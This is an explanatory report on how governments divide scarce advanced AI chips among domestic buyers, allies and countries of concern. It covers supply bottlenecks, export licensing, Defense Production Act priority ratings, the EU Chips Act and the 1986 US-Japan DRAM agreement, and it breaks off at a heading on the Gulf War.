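# How governments allocate scarce advanced chips between domestic users and allies

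## What is scarce, and who decides where it goes

Advanced chips are processors fast enough to train or run large artificial intelligence (AI) models in a data centre. A handful of companies design them, even fewer can manufacture them, and buyers now want more than the industry can make. Sellers usually decide who gets them, but sometimes a government reserves supply for its own firms and agencies, promises a quantity to an ally, or refuses a buyer abroad. Governments have done this through priority orders that move a customer up a factory's queue, caps on how much a country may import, export conditions that put domestic customers first, and allotments negotiated country by country. Similar disputes over powerful computers date back to the 1960s.

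Most advanced chips are graphics processing units (GPUs), which American companies such as Nvidia and AMD design. *Congress Enters the Chip Wars* (Khawam, 2026) describes their two jobs: training, which builds a model by processing vast datasets, and inference, which runs the finished model each time somebody uses it. Both require huge numbers of simple calculations at once, which a GPU handles much better than an ordinary processor. Inference continues for as long as people use the model, and its owner needs more chips as use grows.

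Demand is growing quickly, as Nvidia's accounts show. Its data-centre revenue was $107.6 billion in the three months to October 25, 2026, 110% more than a year earlier. TSMC, a Taiwanese contract manufacturer, makes most of Nvidia's chips. It has historically added capacity at a mid-to-high single-digit percentage a year, according to a Korean report on its October earnings call (박, *TSMC "반도체 수요 둔화 징후 전혀 없다"*, 2026). The two rates are not strictly comparable, because revenue measures dollars rather than chips, but the gap is large. TSMC's chairman, C.C. Wei, told reporters in June that "customer demand has outstripped what we can supply" (Wang, *TSMC says AI demand affecting supply*, 2026).

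### From design to data centre

Three physical inputs go into every advanced chip: logic wafers, the silicon discs that carry the processor's circuits; high-bandwidth memory, which sits in stacks beside the processor and feeds it data; and advanced packaging, which joins the two. Epoch AI, a research group that measures trends in AI, covers all three in its dataset *Introducing the AI Chip Components Explorer* (2026). TSMC makes the wafers and does the packaging. Three companies make the memory: SK Hynix and Samsung in South Korea, and Micron in the United States.

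Much of the shortage comes from how long it takes to make chips and expand factories. Epoch AI estimates that factories make the logic part of a chip about 16 weeks before the finished product ships and package it about 8 weeks before. An order placed today therefore takes roughly four months to fill, even if every factory involved has room. Adding capacity takes years. On the October call, partially transcribed in Chinese in *台积电法说会* (张, 2026), TSMC said it would build one more plant in Tainan, Taiwan, for its 3-nanometre process (the number labels a manufacturing generation, and smaller means newer). That plant should start volume production in the first half of 2028, and a second plant in Arizona should start in the third quarter of 2027. In the meantime, the company is converting older 5-nanometre equipment to 3-nanometre work. It also has nearly 20 plants under construction, but the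 machines for them are in short supply too.

Design is the one link in the supply chain that does not limit how many chips can be made, since a company can print a finished design on as many wafers as it can buy. But American companies control chip design, and American, Japanese and Dutch companies control the machines that chip factories need, so Washington has leverage over processors made entirely outside the United States.

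Foundry capacity, the number of wafers that contract chipmakers can process in a given period, was fairly easy to get until recently. Epoch AI estimates that the four largest designers of AI chips (Nvidia, Google, AMD and Amazon) used only about 12% of the world's advanced logic production in 2025. Makers of phones, personal computers and networking gear used most of the rest, and an AI company that needed more wafers could outbid them. That room to expand has shrunk as Nvidia's newest generation, Rubin, moves to the 3-nanometre process. By September 2026, TSMC was short of 3-nanometre, 2-nanometre and packaging capacity at the same time, according to *TSMC 3nm, 2nm, and CoWoS stay tight* (Chen, 2026).

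High-bandwidth memory has been scarce for longer. The same four designers bought over 90% of the world's supply in 2025, by value. By then, American export controls had blocked most sales to China, previously a large buyer, and the four had more than replaced China's lost purchases. Newer processors also need more memory. Nvidia's B300 has 288 gigabytes, compared with 141 on its older H200. Epoch AI calculates that memory rose from 52% to 63% of the four designers' component spending between early 2024 and late 2025. In May 2026 all three memory makers were effectively sold out, and Epoch AI expected the shortage to last through 2027.

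Packaging capacity was tight, then loosened, and is tight again. The key method is TSMC's CoWoS (chip-on-wafer-on-substrate), which sets the processor and its memory side by side on a thin layer of silicon wiring. It was the main bottleneck in late 2024 and early 2025. TSMC then expanded quickly. Epoch AI, drawing on outside estimates, puts TSMC's CoWoS capacity at 13,000 to 16,000 wafers a month at the end of 2023 and 65,000 to 75,000 at the end of 2025. At an earnings conference in July 2026, Wei still described capacity as "extremely tight" (Wang, 2026, *TSMC's CoWoS capacity remains 'extremely tight' as OSAT partners ramp expansion*).

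The analyst newsletter techsoda argued in mid-2026, in *Cortex Advisory Research Note #3*, that memory allocation had replaced packaging as the binding constraint. Wei has better information about his own factories, and the newsletter relies on early supply-chain estimates. But both views could be right, because the limit can differ between companies. A designer with plenty of memory under contract may be waiting for packaging, while a rival has packaging slots but lacks the memory to use them. Smaller parts can also hold up an order. Broadcom, another American chip designer, has named optical components and circuit boards as limits alongside wafers and packaging, according to EconoTimes' *Broadcom Needs More TSMC Wafer Supply as AI Demand Exceeds Chip Capacity* (2026).

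Advanced chips are also useless without electricity. In June, Wei listed power among the bottlenecks, alongside chip capacity, equipment and upstream suppliers, as Chen noted in *TSMC says AI demand is straining entire supply chain, not just chipmakers* (2026). By October, TSMC had sent its own teams to check construction and power supply at American data centres, and it reported that demand still exceeded supply after allowing for both. TSMC was trying to calm investors during a sell-off in chip shares, so its report should be treated with some caution, but it also had reason to be accurate because overestimating demand would leave it with idle plants. In late 2026, power probably limits particular sites, while wafers, memory and packaging limit the total supply.

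Two reports from the same event differ slightly on the outlook. 박 reported that TSMC expects supply to be tighter in 2027 than in 2026. 郑 (2026) reported in *台积电季度净利润创新高，AI需求旺盛、加速全球扩产* that Wei said the supply gap was still large and that he could not tell whether it would widen or narrow, because customers kept raising their orders while TSMC built more capacity.

### How sellers share out the supply

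When no government intervenes, advanced chips are allocated in two rounds. Chip designers first compete for wafers, memory and packaging, and then cloud companies, AI laboratories and other users compete for the finished chips. Price matters in both rounds, but neither works like an auction, because buyers reserve most of the supply long before it is made.

Long contracts largely determine where scarce supply goes. A company that signs very large ones secures supply for years, and newcomers bid for what is left. In November 2026 Colette Kress, then Nvidia's interim chief executive, said that the company's supply agreements extend to the end of the decade (Kerravala, 2026, *What we learned from Nvidia's first earnings call without Jensen Huang*). Nvidia's total commitments to suppliers and customers had reached $540 billion (Shilov, 2026, *Nvidia's revenue hits $115.8 billion as Vera Rubin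 generates $20 billion*).

Major customers have reportedly offered to pay for new production lines at SK Hynix, and even for the lithography machines, made by the Dutch company ASML, that print the finest circuit patterns. Unlike an ordinary deposit, which only moves one buyer ahead of another, this money would eventually increase the supply available to everyone, though the payer presumably expects to be served first.

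The seller decides the rest. Chen describes how TSMC adjusted its allocation of advanced capacity as its large customers changed their orders. Nvidia and Apple continued to dominate, and Annapurna, the chip unit of Amazon's cloud business, gained 3-nanometre capacity after it sent TSMC more AI designs. TSMC plans new capacity with its customers and their customers, so cloud companies can influence those plans even when Nvidia places the order. In memory, the buyer makes some of the decisions. Nvidia certified three suppliers for the newest type in June 2026, but techsoda cites early estimates that SK Hynix kept 60 to 70% of the allocation for the Rubin generation and Samsung 20 to 30%.

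Sellers can allocate chips this way without asking whether a buyer is domestic or foreign, or what the chips are for. The method favours large, rich customers that can commit years ahead. A university, a start-up or a defence agency on an annual budget can rarely do that, and neither can most small states. Much of the pressure on governments to intervene comes from buyers who cannot commit that far ahead.

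### Why governments treat computing power as a security matter

A chip used to answer customers' questions can also be used for military planning or intelligence work, and the seller has little way of knowing which after delivery. Khawam cites Tencent, a Chinese company that is likely to buy American chips and that the US Defense Department lists as a "Chinese Military Company". He also cites Janet Egan and James Sanders of the Center for a New American Security, a Washington think tank, who concluded that a buyer in China could redirect chips after they arrived and that promises about their use would be hard to verify.

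Governments also care about who leads in AI research, where the number of chips matters as well as their quality. Matt Pottinger, a former US deputy national security adviser, calls China's inability to buy or mass-produce advanced chips the central obstacle to its overtaking the United States. Pottinger argues for strict controls, so his view is unsurprising, but Alibaba's top AI scientist made a similar assessment in January 2026, giving at most a 20% chance that the world's leading AI company would be Chinese within five years, mainly because of a shortage of computing power.

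Control over chip exports also gives governments bargaining power. For years American officials held that national security export controls were not up for negotiation, but the second Trump administration changed that position. It banned sales to China of the H20, a cut-down Nvidia chip, in April 2025, allowed them again a few months later, and in December said it would permit sales of the far more powerful H200, with a 25% tariff going to the US Treasury. David Sacks, then the White House's lead adviser on AI, defended the change by arguing that it was better for the United States if China depended on American chips than if it built up its own industry. Critics reply that China lacks the chips themselves, so selling them gives away the advantage that was supposed to provide leverage. The disagreement is largely about whether Chinese firms would buy American chips instead of developing their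 own or only until their own were ready. Wei Shaojun, vice chairman of China's semiconductor industry association, has said publicly that the purpose of importing is to catch up.

A government with some control over chip supply deals with three groups of buyers. Domestic users are the firms, universities and agencies at home. Allies are friendly states and the companies in them, and the fear is that they will turn to Chinese suppliers if buying chips becomes too difficult. Countries of concern are the states that US law treats as adversaries for chip exports. The list differs between legal texts. In the AI OVERWATCH Act, a bill that a House committee passed in January 2026, it covers China (including Hong Kong and Macau), Russia, North Korea, Iran and Cuba, plus any other state under a US arms embargo that the secretary of state chooses to add.

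Different governments count different buyers as domestic. An Nvidia processor may combine a Californian design, Taiwanese wafers and Korean memory, and the governments of the United States, Taiwan and South Korea each have domestic firms to support.

### Licences and the measure of a chip

The main legal tool for foreign sales is the export licence, a government's permission to send a controlled item to a given buyer or country. In the United States, the Commerce Department's Bureau of Industry and Security issues licences for advanced chips. Sales to close allies can also require a licence.

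To decide which chips need a licence, regulators need a measure of speed, and the American one is total processing performance, or TPP. Roughly, it is the number of operations a chip can perform per second, in trillions, multiplied by the bit length of the numbers it works on:

TPP ≈ trillions of operations per second × bit length

A chip's total processing performance (TPP) is its speed in trillions of operations a second multiplied by the bit length of the numbers it processes. This puts chips on one scale whichever number format their makers advertise. A chip that performs 1,000 trillion operations a second on 16-bit numbers has a TPP of 16,000. Many chips run about twice as fast on 8-bit numbers, which gives about the same TPP.

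Chipmakers have an incentive to design products that fall just below any threshold, and Nvidia designed the H20 to fall below the limits then in force. TPP also doesn't measure how fast a chip can move data in and out of its memory, which matters a great deal for inference. The AI OVERWATCH Act therefore adds separate thresholds for memory bandwidth, and Khawam thinks these might cover the H20 even though its TPP is probably below the TPP threshold.

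Once a chip needs a licence, the outcome depends heavily on the review policy. Under a presumption of denial, officials refuse an application unless there is an exceptional reason to grant it. Under case-by-case review, they weigh each application on its facts. In January 2026 the Bureau moved the H200 and AMD's comparable MI325X from presumption of denial to case-by-case review for buyers in China. The conditions included requiring the exporter to certify that the Chinese customer screens its own clients, and capping shipments of each chip at half its US sales. Officials could still refuse or delay a licence, and the stringent terms held up shipments.

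### When an export costs a domestic buyer a chip

Whether exports leave domestic buyers short depends on the displacement rate, which is the share of exported chips that domestic buyers would otherwise have received. If a company exports 100 chips and domestic buyers would have received 30 of them, the rate is 30%.

Suppose an American company sells one processor abroad while a buyer at home is waiting for another. If the exported processor uses an older type of memory and a factory line with spare capacity, and the domestic buyer's model uses neither, cancelling the export would not help the buyer at home, so the displacement rate is zero. If both processors need the same memory stacks and the memory maker has sold out, the exported stacks could have gone into the domestic buyer's chip. The export then leaves domestic buyers with one fewer chip, and the displacement rate is 100%.

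Real cases fall between full displacement and none, depending on which input is scarce. When logic wafers were scarce, a chip designer could outbid a phone maker, so an extra AI chip export might have displaced a phone processor rather than another AI chip. When high-bandwidth memory is scarce, exports are more likely to displace other AI chips, which use nearly all of it. Even then, the exchange need not be one for one, because by capacity alone one B300 needs about as much memory as two H200s. A domestic buyer whose data centre still lacks electricity loses nothing for now when chips are exported. The effect also depends on the period. Over four months, supply is close to fixed and one customer's gain is another's loss, but over three years export income may help pay for new factories.

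## Priority orders: moving national buyers up a factory's queue

A priority order puts a government's purchase ahead of orders that a factory has already accepted. It adds no capacity, so in the short run another customer waits longer. The United States has used such orders since the Second World War and now issues them under Title I of the Defense Production Act of 1950. The European Union adopted a narrower version for semiconductors in 2023.

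### Wartime origins

Early in World War II, American agencies gave military contracts letter ratings, and they assigned so many high ratings that manufacturers didn't have enough metal to fill their top-priority orders. In November 1942 the War Production Board announced that the Controlled Materials Plan would replace this system for steel, copper and aluminium. The plan gave each claimant agency a fixed quantity of metal to divide among its contractors. Ratings set only the order of delivery, so once most orders have the top rating, someone also has to set quantities.

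The United States and Britain also had to divide supplies between themselves, and in January 1942 they set up joint boards to do it. The Combined Raw Materials Board planned the division of scarce materials, and the Munitions Assignments Board treated the two countries' finished weapons as a common pool and assigned them by strategic need. In June they added a Combined Production and Resources Board to coordinate their production programmes, and Canada joined it later that year. National agencies still gave the orders to factories. The boards were helped by a shared war and a joint military command, which no group of chip-buying allies has today.

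Congress passed the Defense Production Act during the Korean War so that the military could replenish its forces quickly (Schadlow, 2025, *Rebooting the Defense Production Act*). The original law had seven sets of powers. According to Taxpayers for Common Sense, an American budget watchdog, Congress let four of them expire in 1953, including the powers to requisition property and to set prices and wages. Title I was one of the three that remained.

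### How a rating works

The Commerce Department applies Title I to industry through a regulation called the Defense Priorities and Allocations System. The department's Bureau of Industry and Security, which also issues export licences, runs the system. The current rules are in the bureau's *Clarifications and Updates to Defense Priorities and Allocations System Regulation* (2024).

First, the secretary of defense, energy or homeland security must determine in writing that a programme promotes the national defence. The definition is broad and covers energy production, space, emergency preparedness, the protection of critical infrastructure, and military or infrastructure assistance to any foreign nation. Five agencies can then rate orders for approved programmes: the Departments of Defense, Energy, Homeland Security, and Health and Human Services, and the General Services Administration, which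 buys for the rest of the government. Anyone else must apply for permission to rate orders.

A rated order is one that a supplier must by law fill ahead of unrated orders. It is marked either DO or DX, and DX orders take priority over DO orders. The Pentagon reserves DX for a few programmes of the highest priority, and the secretary or deputy secretary of defense must approve each one. A second code, such as A7 for defence electronics, identifies the programme but gives no extra priority. The order must also state a specific delivery date, not "as soon as possible".

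The Code of Federal Regulations' *Part 700—Defense Priorities and Allocations System* normally requires a supplier to accept a rated order. The supplier has 15 working days to answer a DO order and 10 to answer a DX order. It cannot use a factory full of unrated work as a reason to refuse, and it cannot charge more than for a comparable unrated order. If it cannot meet the requested delivery date, it must offer the earliest date it can. The new order must not delay rated orders of equal or higher rank that the supplier has already accepted.

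A supplier may refuse a rated order if the buyer will not meet its usual terms of sale or if it doesn't supply the product. It may also refuse to sell a product it makes only for its own use, provided it has filled no outside orders for it in the past two years. A cloud company that designs its own AI processors and keeps all of them could probably refuse on this ground. If it has sold some in that period, it must accept rated orders up to the quantity, or the share of its production, that it sold.

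The rating then passes down the supply chain. A contractor with a DO-A3 order for a navigation system must put the same rating on its order for the system's semiconductors, and the chip company must do the same with its own suppliers. Small purchases are exempt if the parts will arrive on time anyway. The 2024 rule set the cutoff for these purchases at $125,000, or half of a federal purchasing threshold if that is higher.

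Even a contractor that holds a rated order needs special permission to apply the rating to some purchases, including production equipment, plant expansion and computers that will not become part of the product. Without this permission, a defence contractor cannot extend its customer's rating to a cluster of AI processors for its own engineers. An agency that buys the cluster directly for an approved programme can get priority more easily.

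### One rated order in a full factory

Suppose an American chip factory can process 10,000 wafers in June and is fully booked. A cloud company has booked 6,000 and a phone maker 3,000, both without ratings. A defence contractor has booked the other 1,000 under a DO rating. The factory then receives another DO-rated order for 900 wafers, due at the end of June.

The factory accepts the order, provided it still has time to make the wafers. It leaves the existing defence order alone and takes 900 slots from the two unrated customers. The regulation does not specify how to divide the delay between them. If the factory cuts both by the same proportion, June looks like this:

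| Customer | Rating | Wafers before | Wafers after |
|---|---|---|---|
| Cloud company | None | 6,000 | 5,400 |
| Phone maker | None | 3,000 | 2,700 |
| First defence contractor | DO | 1,000 | 1,000 |
| New defence buyer | DO | 0 | 900 |

If the factory is also full in every later month, the 900 displaced wafers delay every unrated order behind them. Unrated customers normally receive 9,000 wafers a month, so the delay is about three days. They can absorb a single defence order of this size with little trouble, but a rated order for half the factory would be a serious loss.

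Suppose a DX order for 1,000 wafers also arrives. Both DO orders can keep their places in the queue, because the factory still has 8,100 unrated wafers to postpone. A DX rating changes the outcome only when a factory cannot meet all its rated orders at once, perhaps because they need the same machine. If two orders of equal rank conflict, the one with the earlier delivery date goes first. If that does not resolve the conflict, the parties can ask the Commerce Department to intervene, and its directives outrank even DX orders.

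A rated order can be filled faster if the product is standard. A custom chip still needs months of processing after it reaches the front of the queue. But a supplier must divert goods in process, or even finished goods awaiting delivery to an unrated customer, if necessary to meet a rated order. Nvidia sells many buyers the same processors, so a rated order to Nvidia could in principle divert units that were about to ship to a cloud company.

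The regulation treats domestic and foreign customers without rated orders the same. A start-up in Texas and a ministry in Europe both wait behind a Pentagon order, and nothing requires the factory to protect the start-up's order first. Priority orders serve government programmes, so a national AI company benefits only if its work becomes part of one.

### Reserving supply outright

Title I also gives the government an allocation power for cases where priority orders cannot meet defence needs or would cause severe and prolonged disruption. The Commerce Department can order a supplier to set aside capacity for future rated orders, divert materials from one use to another, or stay within a maximum quantity for a given use. It must first draw up a plan assessing the effect on the civilian market, and it may not make any company give up a disproportionate share of that market. The department can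 control how a material is distributed among civilian buyers generally only if the president approves a finding that the material is scarce and critical.

The government last used this power prominently for medical supplies. In April 2020 the Federal Emergency Management Agency held back exports of scarce masks and gloves while it decided whether domestic buyers needed them. It later exempted manufacturers with continuing export contracts, provided they had sent at least 80% of their domestic production to American customers over the previous year. The government could legally do the same with chips made in the United States, which would put domestic buyers ahead of allies in a way that an ordinary rating does not.

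### How an ally obtains an American rating

Allies can also use the American system. Canada has the closest access, because a company making defence goods for the Canadian government can apply to its own procurement ministry for authority to place rated orders in the United States. Buyers in other countries apply to the Pentagon. If a foreign government will use the finished product, that government must first sponsor the request. Applications for critical infrastructure, such as an electricity grid, go to the Commerce Department and require a finding that the help promotes American national defence.

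An allied defence ministry could therefore ask for priority on American processors. A commercial cloud company in the same country would find this much harder, because it would need the backing of a military or critical-infrastructure programme. In either case, the US government decides, and the ally has no guaranteed quantity.

Security-of-supply arrangements are bilateral understandings that mainly help the Pentagon, by letting it ask companies in a partner country for priority delivery. The 2024 rule listed 16 partners, including Japan, South Korea, the Netherlands and the United Kingdom, but not Taiwan, where TSMC is based. India signed an arrangement that August. South Korea's inclusion matters for high-bandwidth memory. Under the rule, the help available abroad is "informal assistance", and American ratings have no legal authority outside the United States.

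### Europe's crisis stage

The European Chips Act came into force in September 2023, after the 2021 chip shortage had stopped production lines at European car plants. Its priority powers are available only during a formally declared crisis. A serious disruption to semiconductor supply or trade must have caused significant shortages, and those shortages must be doing serious harm by keeping critical sectors, such as energy, health, transport or defence, from obtaining or repairing essential products. The European Commission proposes declaring a crisis, and the member states decide in the Council, for up to 12 months at a time.

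During the crisis stage, the Commission can require companies to report their capacity and stocks. It can also buy chips on behalf of member states that ask it to, which gives them more bargaining power and stops them from bidding against each other. Its strongest power is the priority-rated order, which obliges a chipmaker to produce what a critical sector needs, at a fair and reasonable price, ahead of its other contracts.

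These orders apply mainly to plants that hold a special status under the Act and to companies that accepted the obligation in return for public support. The Commission can also impose one on a company in the EU that is already under a foreign government's priority order, if the foreign order significantly affects Europe's critical sectors. A company may ask for release if it cannot perform the order or if the burden would be unreasonable. A company that ignores an order deliberately or through gross negligence faces penalties of up to 1.5% of its average daily turnover for each working day, with a lower ceiling for small firms. Fines for misleading information can reach €300,000.

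By the end of 2025 the EU had never activated the crisis stage, even that October, when China blocked exports of Nexperia's chips because the Dutch government had intervened at the company, and European carmakers warned of stoppages. The Act required the Commission to review it by September 2026, and the Commission had begun consulting on a revision a year earlier. An obvious change would be to extend priority orders to plants that have had no public support. That might help a carmaker, but it would do little for AI companies, because no European factory makes Nvidia's processors or the memory used with them.

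### The American law in late 2026

The Defense Production Act was in force in early December 2026, but most of it was due to expire on December 11. It had already lapsed in October and November 2025. Congress revived it, extended it to September 30, 2026, and then extended it again through a clause in a stopgap spending law (Senate Appropriations Committee, *Division B—Authorizing Extensions*, 2026). The law passed 90–6 in the Senate and 370–48 in the House, according to GovCon Wire's *New CR Blocks New Defense Production Starts*, so the Act doesn't seem to lack support.

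Suppliers would still have some obligations if the Defense Production Act lapsed again. During the last lapse, the law firm Haynes Boone advised in *Defense Production Act Lapse Effects on Rated Contracts and Orders* that agencies could not issue new rated contracts or add ratings to old ones, but could arguably keep placing rated orders under contracts that already had them. The regulation is also based on a separate priorities power in the Selective Service Act. President George H. W. Bush delegated that power to the Commerce Department in January 1991, when the Defense Production Act had lapsed and the Gulf War was about to begin.

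The Congressional Research Service's *The DPA Modernization Act of 2026* (2026) describes a pending bill for a longer renewal, which would extend the Act to 2031 and restrict Title I priorities to declared national emergencies, natural disasters and public health emergencies. A House committee approved it 41–0 in April. In June, Davidson (2026), *Amendment to the Rules Committee Print 119–33*, proposed adding its text to the annual defence bill. The Pentagon routinely rates almost all its contracts, so the restriction could matter a great deal. But presidents declare emergencies easily. President Trump declared an energy emergency in January 2025, and a president could plausibly connect power for data centres to it.

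There is no public case of the government using a rating to secure AI chips or equipment for an AI data centre. Such use could have gone unreported, because ratings are written into individual contracts that agencies rarely publicise. Ratings on military electronics orders routinely extend to the semiconductors in them, some of which may well be AI processors.

Nvidia came closest to a public test in November 2026, when The Washington Post reported that Defense Secretary Pete Hegseth and other officials had discussed threatening to use the Act to press the company's board to reinstate Jensen Huang as chief executive. The Pentagon told Newsweek that the discussions "never happened" (*Pentagon denies Pete Hegseth floated wartime law to pressure Nvidia*, 2026). The Act does not let a president make personnel changes at a private company (The Jerusalem Post, *Pete Hegseth, officials weighed using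 emergency law to reinstate Nvidia's Huang*), but an unnamed official said it could force Nvidia to shift production to military projects and so cut its potential profits. Rated orders could redirect production, but their effect on profits is less clear, since Nvidia could charge its usual price and the Pentagon could order only what an approved programme needed.

Recent uses of the Act for related industries have mostly avoided compulsion. In June 2026 President Trump invoked it for munitions to seek voluntary agreements with industry, according to Reuters' *Trump invokes Defense Production Act for munitions, supply chains* (2026). In April he issued determinations on power grids and other energy infrastructure, with rising demand from data centres as part of the background. *Defense Production Act Determinations Could Reshape Domestic Energy and Infrastructure Strategy*, by the law firm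 Foley & Lardner, explains that those determinations rest on the Act's financing powers and do not require companies to do anything.

The Energy Department's management contractors run most of the national laboratories, which buy some of the government's largest computers. According to the Federation of American Scientists' *Trump's DPA Play*, an executive order of March 2026 gave the department direct Title I authority over contracts for energy needs. The law firm Covington's *Adjusting Certain Delegations* (2026) instead describes the order as a clarification of earlier ones. In August the department issued *Priorities and Allocation Program* (2026), its instructions on how it communicates rating authority to these contractors.

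### The case against priority orders

Critics worry first about hoarding. A customer who fears losing its place has a reason to order early and to order too much, which makes the queue longer. The regulation forbids rated buyers to order more than they need or sooner, and wilful violation is a crime, but unrated buyers can still pad their orders. Another part of Title I bans people from accumulating materials that the president has designated as scarce, but it would cover chips only if a president designated them. The risk of hoarding is probably small while rated orders take a few per cent of output, and it would grow quickly if the government started claiming large shares.

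Priority orders could also discourage investment, because customers who sign long contracts or help pay for new production lines would pay less for a reservation that the government could override. In *The Defense Production Act*, written for the libertarian Cato Institute, Grabow (2026) objects more broadly that the Act has turned from a wartime measure into a general tool for presidents of both parties to intervene in the economy. Defenders can reply that the supplier loses no sale, since it receives its normal price and serves the delayed customer later. The Act also protects the supplier from lawsuits over contracts it broke to comply. The delayed customer, however, gets no compensation, and a delay of a few months can be expensive in AI. Defenders have a good case for occasional orders that meet urgent needs. Schadlow, who is sympathetic to the Act's defence purpose, credits it with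 filling gaps in particular emergencies but finds its record mixed on lasting improvements to the industrial base.

For advanced chips, the most practical objection to priority orders is that the factories are mostly abroad. TSMC must obey an American rating at its plants in Arizona but not at those in Taiwan, and the South Korean lines that make most high-bandwidth memory are also exempt. Washington can partly get around this by rating an order to the American company that sells the finished processor. Nvidia, for example, would then have to give the government chips it had planned to deliver elsewhere, wherever they were made. But this only redistributes chips Nvidia was already due to receive. The United States would have to ask for more wafers to be started in Taiwan or more memory to be stacked in South Korea, because it can't compel either.

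## When the factory is in another country

A government that wants chips from a foreign factory has to persuade the company that owns it or the government that hosts it. American, European and Asian officials have tried this several times since the 1980s, using diplomatic appeals, trade agreements and threats of tariffs. They have usually got help with small, urgent orders but very little extra supply when the factories were full.

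### Japan's memory chips, 1986 to 1991

The best-documented case began with a glut in 1985, when the market for DRAM (dynamic random-access memory, a computer's working memory) shrank by about 60%. The price of a 64-kilobit chip fell from roughly $3.00 in early 1984 to $0.75 by mid-1985, according to Irwin (1996) in *Trade Politics and the Semiconductor Industry*. Intel and most other American producers stopped making DRAM, and only Texas Instruments and Micron still sold American DRAM on the open market.

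American chipmakers accused their Japanese rivals of dumping, or selling below cost, so Washington asked Japan for higher prices rather than more chips. Under the US–Japan Semiconductor Agreement of September 1986, the US Commerce Department set a minimum American price for each Japanese company's chips, based on that company's costs. Japan's Ministry of International Trade and Industry (MITI) agreed to monitor prices in other export markets too. Otherwise, computer makers elsewhere would have paid less for chips than their American competitors. In a secret letter, Japan also recognised the American industry's expectation that foreign companies would win slightly more than 20% of the Japanese chip market within five years.

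Representatives of the American chip industry often waited in a room next to the talks, ready to advise. Computer makers, who bought the memory chips, had much less influence. The first minimum prices, issued in August, almost doubled the American price of a 256-kilobit chip by late September.

MITI had no legal power to tell a company how much to produce, but it could apply pressure. It issued quarterly forecasts of supply and demand, urged manufacturers to keep production close to the forecasts, and in February 1987 recommended a 10% cut in output. It also controlled export licences, which Japan had introduced to keep sensitive technology from communist countries. In January 1987 MITI lowered the value at which a shipment needed a licence from ¥1 million to ¥50,000. Applications almost doubled, and some took several months, according to *Japan – Trade in Semi-Conductors* (1988), a panel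 report under the General Agreement on Tariffs and Trade (GATT), which then governed world trade. According to Irwin, a company that ignored MITI's advice could face unexpected delays.

Many companies evaded the guidance at first. Traders bought cheap chips in Asia, flew them to Canada or Mexico and smuggled them into the United States by car. About 25,000 chips fit in a car boot, so a price gap of $2 a chip was worth tens of thousands of dollars a trip. In April 1987 President Reagan imposed 100% tariffs on $300 million worth of Japanese computers, televisions and power tools, partly because cheap sales to other countries had continued. Japanese chipmakers then followed MITI's directions more closely.

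The agreement also hurt buyers in countries outside it. Hong Kong told the GATT panel that the price of a 256-kilobit chip had risen by 20 to 50% in a year. Singapore said that deliveries that had taken four to six weeks now took as long as three months, and that small local firms without long-term contracts suffered most. The European Community, which had brought the complaint, argued that Japan was illegally restricting exports.

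Japan replied that its requests were not binding and that companies were limiting exports in their own interest. But in a paper for Washington in April 1987, it had said that it "exercised administrative guidance to achieve production cut-backs". The panel ruled against Japan, reasoning that an informal request counts as an export restriction if companies have enough incentive to comply and the restriction depends essentially on government action. In March 1989 Japan announced that it would abolish the forecasting committee and check prices only after export, according to the trade bulletin SUNS (1989).

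By then, the glut had become a shortage. Computer sales recovered in 1987, and Japanese memory plants were soon running close to capacity. American spot prices, which buyers without contracts pay, roughly quadrupled in the first months of 1988, according to *Semiconductor Dependency and Strategic Trade Policy* (Flamm, 1993). Contract prices rose less. Irwin reports that a 256-kilobit chip rose from about $2.20 at the end of 1986 to $3.50 at the end of 1988, although the price of an ageing memory chip normally falls every year.

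Large Japanese buyers were mostly spared, because long-term prices in Japan hardly changed. Japanese producers reported that regional guidelines for allocating exports were in place by late 1987, and new administrative steps made it harder for brokers to ship chips abroad without approval from the manufacturer and the government. Some American customers suspected revenge for the tariffs. Irwin thinks it more likely that Japanese companies served their long-standing customers first, as they usually did in a shortage. Either way, Japan's computer makers paid less for memory than their American competitors. Baldwin (1994), in *The impact of the 1986 US-Japan semiconductor agreement*, concludes that the price floor harmed American industry more than Japanese industry, partly for this reason.

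Estimates of the cost are rough. Irwin cites the economists Gary Hufbauer and Kimberly Elliott, who put the loss to buyers at $1.2 billion, the gain to American chipmakers at $260 million and the gain to foreign ones at $835 million. On those figures, the United States lost about $940 million overall. Another economist, Arthur Denzau, estimated that computer manufacturing lost one job for every job the agreement saved in American DRAM production.

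Flamm modelled a worst case in which producers of the next generation of chip, the one-megabit DRAM, formed a cartel once they had built their factories. In the simulation, buyers lost $31.5 billion over the chip's five-year life and producers gained $4.5 billion. These figures assume a full cartel, so they don't measure what happened in 1988, but they show that buyers can lose far more from restricted output than sellers gain.

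### Did MITI cause the shortage?

Economists disagree about how much of the 1988 shortage to blame on MITI. Flamm considers three explanations, which could all be partly true. Producers may simply have underestimated demand and overestimated how quickly their factories would improve. MITI's guidance may have held back output and investment. The Japanese companies may have jointly used their market power to raise prices.

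American chipmakers preferred the last explanation, that Japanese companies had sold at a loss to drive out competitors and were now collecting the profits. Tech Monitor reported in 1988 that one defender of the agreement had argued that scrapping it would not add a single chip to the supply.

That was probably true in the short run. From late 1987 to late 1989, American contract prices for 256-kilobit chips were well above the official minimums, so the minimums were not keeping prices up. The factories were also nearly full, so MITI had little idle capacity to release. But MITI had also guided companies' investment, reportedly into 1988, and a production line that a company decided not to build in 1987 could not make chips in 1988. Irwin attributes the price rise mainly to the surge in computer demand and to MITI's production cut, which by then had affected decisions about new capacity.

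Irwin also compares DRAMs with EPROMs, another type of memory chip. The agreement set minimum prices for EPROMs too, but their price did not jump in 1988. American companies had never left the EPROM market, so Japanese producers had much less power over it. This suggests that the price floors alone did not cause the DRAM shortage, and that the concentration of production in one country also mattered. MITI's guidance probably made the shortage worse, but nobody has been able to separate its effect from that of rising demand.

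The evidence on collusion reflects worse on American policy than on MITI. When three Japanese companies tried to freeze output on their own in 1981, two others increased theirs and the attempt collapsed. Flamm finds that before 1986 such restraint lasted only when politicians or officials stepped in to calm a trade dispute. In 1989, with demand weakening and the government under pressure not to intervene, the companies still cut production at about the same time. One participant told Flamm that managers from the major companies met unofficially, all with printouts of each other's output and capacity. Flamm argued in a later book, reviewed in *Flawed Policy* in Issues in Science and Technology, that the United States had unintentionally encouraged a cartel.

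The United States didn't get its DRAM industry back. In 1989 several American companies planned a joint manufacturer, U.S. Memories. It collapsed in January 1990 because it had raised too little money and other large buyers, such as Apple, would not commit to future purchases. High prices did speed up the entry of three South Korean companies, Samsung, Hyundai and Goldstar. The chip businesses of Hyundai and Goldstar later merged into what is now SK Hynix.

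### Requests during the Gulf War

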